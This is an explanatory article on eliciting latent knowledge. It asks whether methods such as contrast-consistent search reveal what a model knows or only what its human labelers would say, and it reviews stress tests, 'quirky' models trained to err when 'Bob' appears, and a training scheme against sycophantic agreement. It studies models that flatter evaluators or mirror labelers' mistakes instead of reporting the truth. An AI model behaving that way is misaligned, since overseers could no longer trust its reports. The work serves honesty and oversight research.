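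Christiano and colleagues also describe a knowledge gap that might never appear in tests with today's labelers. Even if AI assistants help labelers learn whatever science they need, gradient descent might still acquire some of that knowledge with less compute. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold could take far less compute than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. A developer with a fixed compute budget would then have a model that knows things even the assisted labelers don't.

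The evidence from mathematics is mixed. Researchers published a simpler 3SUM algorithm about six weeks after Claude's, but people have so far understood only parts of the 3-SAT proof.

### Methods that use no human labels

Some methods don't use human labelers. A researcher who helped develop one of them argued in 2022 that nothing about such a method changes when models surpass people, because it doesn't depend on whether a person could have answered the question. If the method finds the truth on questions that people can answer, that is some evidence that it will also do so on questions they can't.

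The method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". A simple classifier reads the model's internal activations for each statement and gives a probability that the statement is true. Call these probabilities p₁ and p₂. The classifier has no correct answers to learn from, so training instead minimises

(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)².

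The first part is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for two contradictory statements. The second part stops the classifier from giving both statements a probability of 0.5. The total is zero only if one statement gets 1 and the other gets 0.

Properties other than truth also fit this formula. Suppose half the questions end with the word "banana" and the other half with "shed". A classifier could give 1 to "yes" and 0 to "no" after "banana", and the reverse after "shed". It would fit perfectly while detecting only which word was present, and CCS often found such classifiers in experiments. A classifier that predicts whether a typical labeler would accept a statement fits equally well, so consistency alone can't separate the two reporters. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, 2023) predicts that later methods without labels will also struggle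 to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates.

The researcher who made the 2022 argument also guessed that models at the time might represent only what a human would say, and that superhuman models might also represent their own view. This guess weakens the argument, because if a model has no separate view, a direct translator has no such view to read, and a method that seems to work has only found what a human would say. The method might keep finding that even after models develop views of their own.

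The guess doesn't fit the leading models of late 2026, since Claude's 3SUM algorithm contradicted what almost any specialist would have said. It may still fit the small open models that researchers usually test these methods on. But even a small model can combine facts from thousands of writers, so "what a human would say" depends on which human is meant.

The same researcher suggested using questions that no person can answer to separate the two signals in a superhuman model. On these questions, the signal for human opinion should be near 50%, while the signal for the model's own view should be confident. This works only if people are unsure. Most specialists were confidently wrong about 3SUM, and about half the judges in Carro and colleagues' debates started with a false belief. In such cases both signals would be confident, and the experimenter would need an answer key to choose between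 them.

The proposal also assumes that a model contains few candidate signals, perhaps two to eight and at worst about a thousand. Ten yes-or-no questions could single out one of 1,024 candidates if each question ruled out half of those remaining. But the candidates would have to disagree on all ten questions, and the experimenter would have to know the answers. Testing the method may therefore still require a knowledge gap, even though training requires no labels.

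### Stress tests with a professor's opinion

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether such methods still find the truth when something else is more prominent. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, grade-school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and asked it to judge which solution was more correct.

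The researchers then randomly chose one of the two solutions and made it stand out. In one version, they added a line in which the user was unsure but reported a professor's answer, which matched one of the solutions. In the others, they changed a solution's punctuation or put it in the past or future tense.

They tried direct questions, prompts with examples that the model had labeled itself, and classifiers such as CCS. They also trained a classifier on correct labels for a much easier task (deciding which of two numbers is larger) and tested several combinations of methods.

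| What made one solution stand out | Accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's answer agreed with it | Fell by more than 10 points |
| Unusual punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The professor was right half the time, so a method that always agreed with the professor would score 50%. Suppose a method scored 80% on the original problems. If it then followed the professor on a third of the problems and otherwise worked as before, it would score 70%. A 10-point drop can therefore mean that the professor determined a third of the answers.

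Some of the data already contained a distraction. When the researchers asked whether statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact were factually correct, almost every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The only exceptions were methods that combined many classifiers, each based on a direction in which the model's activations varied strongly. When the researchers asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, all but one method's answers matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness.

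The methods also had trouble with rare events. In another test, they had to distinguish safe sequences of computer commands from ones that downloaded and ran malware. When at least 99% of the training sequences were safe, only the classifier trained on comparing numbers scored above 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It never saw these sequences in training, and it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with the small one.

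The methods were also poor at recognising questions without a correct answer. When the researchers mixed political opinions with mathematics, the methods were often about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. One prompting method classified all politically liberal answers as correct, according to a summary of the work by Canavan and colleagues.

These results undermine the inference from success on questions humans can answer to success on harder ones. The methods depend on truth being the most prominent feature of the questions, even though nothing in them limits them to human-level questions. The most prominent feature can change from one subject to the next, and without an answer key nobody will notice the change. The methods also weren't entirely free of labels, because the researchers used correct answers to pick the part of the network where CCS worked best and to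 decide which end of a classifier's scale meant "true".

The professor is only a rough stand-in for a labeler. The professor's opinion appeared in the prompt, whereas a model would have to infer what its labelers think. The opinion was also random, so the models had no pattern of mistakes to learn. The models answered without reasoning first. The tests show that these methods can follow a person's stated view instead of the truth, but they don't measure how often a method would follow the unstated views of real labelers.

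### Does a text predictor contain only simulated people?

Some people think a model trained only to predict human writing has no hidden knowledge of its own to find, because it can contain only simulated people. In their view, the closest thing would be a sort of average human opinion, which the model adjusts to suit whoever is supposed to be speaking. Post-training might add something more.

Critics reply that a good predictor needs some notion of what is true. Suppose that in a story a mother has baked cookies and her children are going to the kitchen to eat them, but the father has secretly finished them all. The children expect cookies, but a good predictor continues the story with their disappointment, so it has to track the facts separately from what the children believe. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't show that the model knows anything no person does, because whoever wrote the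 story knows about the father.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) provide stronger evidence from chess in *Transcendence*. They trained a model on transcripts of games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They prove that low-temperature sampling, which favors the moves to which the model assigns the highest probability, can produce this effect.

For example, suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among five worse moves, with 12% choosing each. A model that imitated the players faithfully would play the best move 40% of the time, while one that always chose the most popular move would play it every time.

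A model that has learned only from human players can beat each of them. But a majority vote of those players would also find the best move, so the model could far outperform individual players without outperforming the group. An experimenter who compares a model only with individual labelers can't tell whether its advantage comes from this kind of averaging or from knowledge that the whole group lacks.

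The simulated-people view also describes the leading models less well than it described GPT-3. Developers now train models on problems that a computer can check, so a model can learn things that nobody has written down. In a test, it doesn't much matter whether a right answer comes from "the model itself" or from an expert it simulates, because a model simulating less knowledgeable labelers would get the question wrong. The source matters more when developers rely on the reporter elsewhere, because a model simulating an expert would also repeat the expert's mistakes.

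### Is one superhuman skill enough?

A more optimistic view is that a single task at which the model outperforms its labelers would supply the discriminating questions, so researchers don't need a model that knows more than people about everything. The measurements support this, although some of the tasks at which models outperform people, such as predicting the next token, are of little practical use.

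A more suitable task is guessing which of two blog posts was written by a man. The models were right about 80% of the time and the people about 60%, but the number of discriminating questions also depends on how their mistakes overlapped. The last column below shows roughly how many pairs an experiment needs for an 80% chance of detecting the direct translator's lead.

| Overlap of the mistakes | Only the model right (b) | Only the people right (c) | Discriminating (b + c) | Pairs needed |
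|---|---|---|---|---|
| People miss every pair that the model misses | 20% | 0% | 20% | 37 |
| The mistakes are unrelated | 32% | 12% | 44% | 85 |
| No pair defeats both | 40% | 20% | 60% | 115 |

The knowledge gap is between 20 and 40 points, so 100 pairs would be enough or nearly enough. If the people's true accuracy is 70%, the top of its plausible range, the experiment might need about 390 pairs.

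Scores this close to chance may also come from random guessing, which would leave no pattern in people's mistakes for a simulator to copy. People who knew the answer to 20% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 60%. An experimenter can check for this by giving the same pairs to a second group. If both groups are guessing, the second group will be wrong on about half of the pairs that the first group missed. A much higher share would mean that people have mistaken beliefs in common, such as a stereotype about what men write about.

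A clear result on this task would be weak evidence about other subjects. A reporter could give the model's own view about who wrote a blog post and still repeat its labelers' opinions about medicine. Given the impossibility result of Friedl and colleagues, a good record on one kind of question can't guarantee honesty on another.

### Gaps that experimenters build

Experimenters can also create a gap instead of looking for one. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer correctly for "Alice". The best classifier trained on the models' internal activations recovered 75% of the difference between truthful and untruthful answers on questions harder than those it was trained on.

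The arithmetic experiment in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* imitates a flawed labeler more directly. A small model is given a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, and must output whether the answer is correct. Its reward depends on the suggestibility of an imaginary evaluator, *s*, and *s* varies between 0.5 and 1.5 during training.

| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
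|---|---|---|
| **User is right** | 1 or *s*, whichever is larger | 0 |
| **User is wrong** | *s* | 1 |

If *s* averages 1, agreeing with a wrong answer earns as much reward on average as correcting it, so a model that doesn't know *s* loses nothing by always agreeing. The proposed remedy is to describe the evaluator's suggestibility in every training prompt, then describe a completely unsuggestible evaluator when people use the model.

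With ordinary training, the model's rate of false agreement was 47.9%, almost the same as before training. With the descriptions, the rate fell to an average of 21.6% over nine runs. The method worked well in six of those runs and failed in the other three.

A model of this size can almost certainly add one-digit numbers, so we can be fairly sure what it knows and what the right answers are. Such tests are weaker in another respect, because the experimenters invent the mistakes. A cardiologist's misjudgments may be much harder for a model to predict than a fixed tendency to agree, and a reporter that avoids one kind of mistake might still learn to reproduce the other.

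### What a sound test needs

A test that could tell a direct translator from a simulator of real labelers needs four things:

- **The labelers' actual answers.** Their average score isn't enough, and several people should answer each question so that the experimenter can separate shared mistakes from slips.
- **An independent answer key.** Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. If the station's wind gauge jams, anyone who relies on those reports will conclude that there is no wind, and only a second station can show otherwise.
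- **Enough discriminating questions.** A small trial can show how far the model's and the labelers' mistakes overlap, and so how many questions the full test needs.
- **Evidence that the model knows the answers.** Otherwise a wrong answer might reflect ignorance rather than simulation. One check is to train a copy of the model on correct labels and see how well it does on new questions.

To test a training method, the experimenter must also train a reporter on the labelers' judgments. The next table compares four existing experiments against these requirements. All four had an answer key that didn't depend on the labelers.

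| Experiment | Source of the human view | Discriminating questions | Evidence that the model knows | Reporter trained on that view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canavan and colleagues, mathematics | An invented professor | About half | Accuracy without the professor | No |
| *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, addition | A reward formula | Those with a wrong sum | The sums are very easy | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues, eight tests | Paid raters | At least 37% | 69% accuracy | No |
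| Blog posts | Five people | 20–60% | 80.5% after training on correct labels | No, but a model saw their labels as examples |

The blog-post experiment comes closest. To complete it, researchers would need to collect several people's judgments on many more pairs, train a model on those judgments, and test it on a few hundred new pairs. The pairs that most people got wrong would be the most informative, because a perfect simulator would get none of them right, while a direct translator would get at least half right if the accuracies stayed at 80% and 60%.
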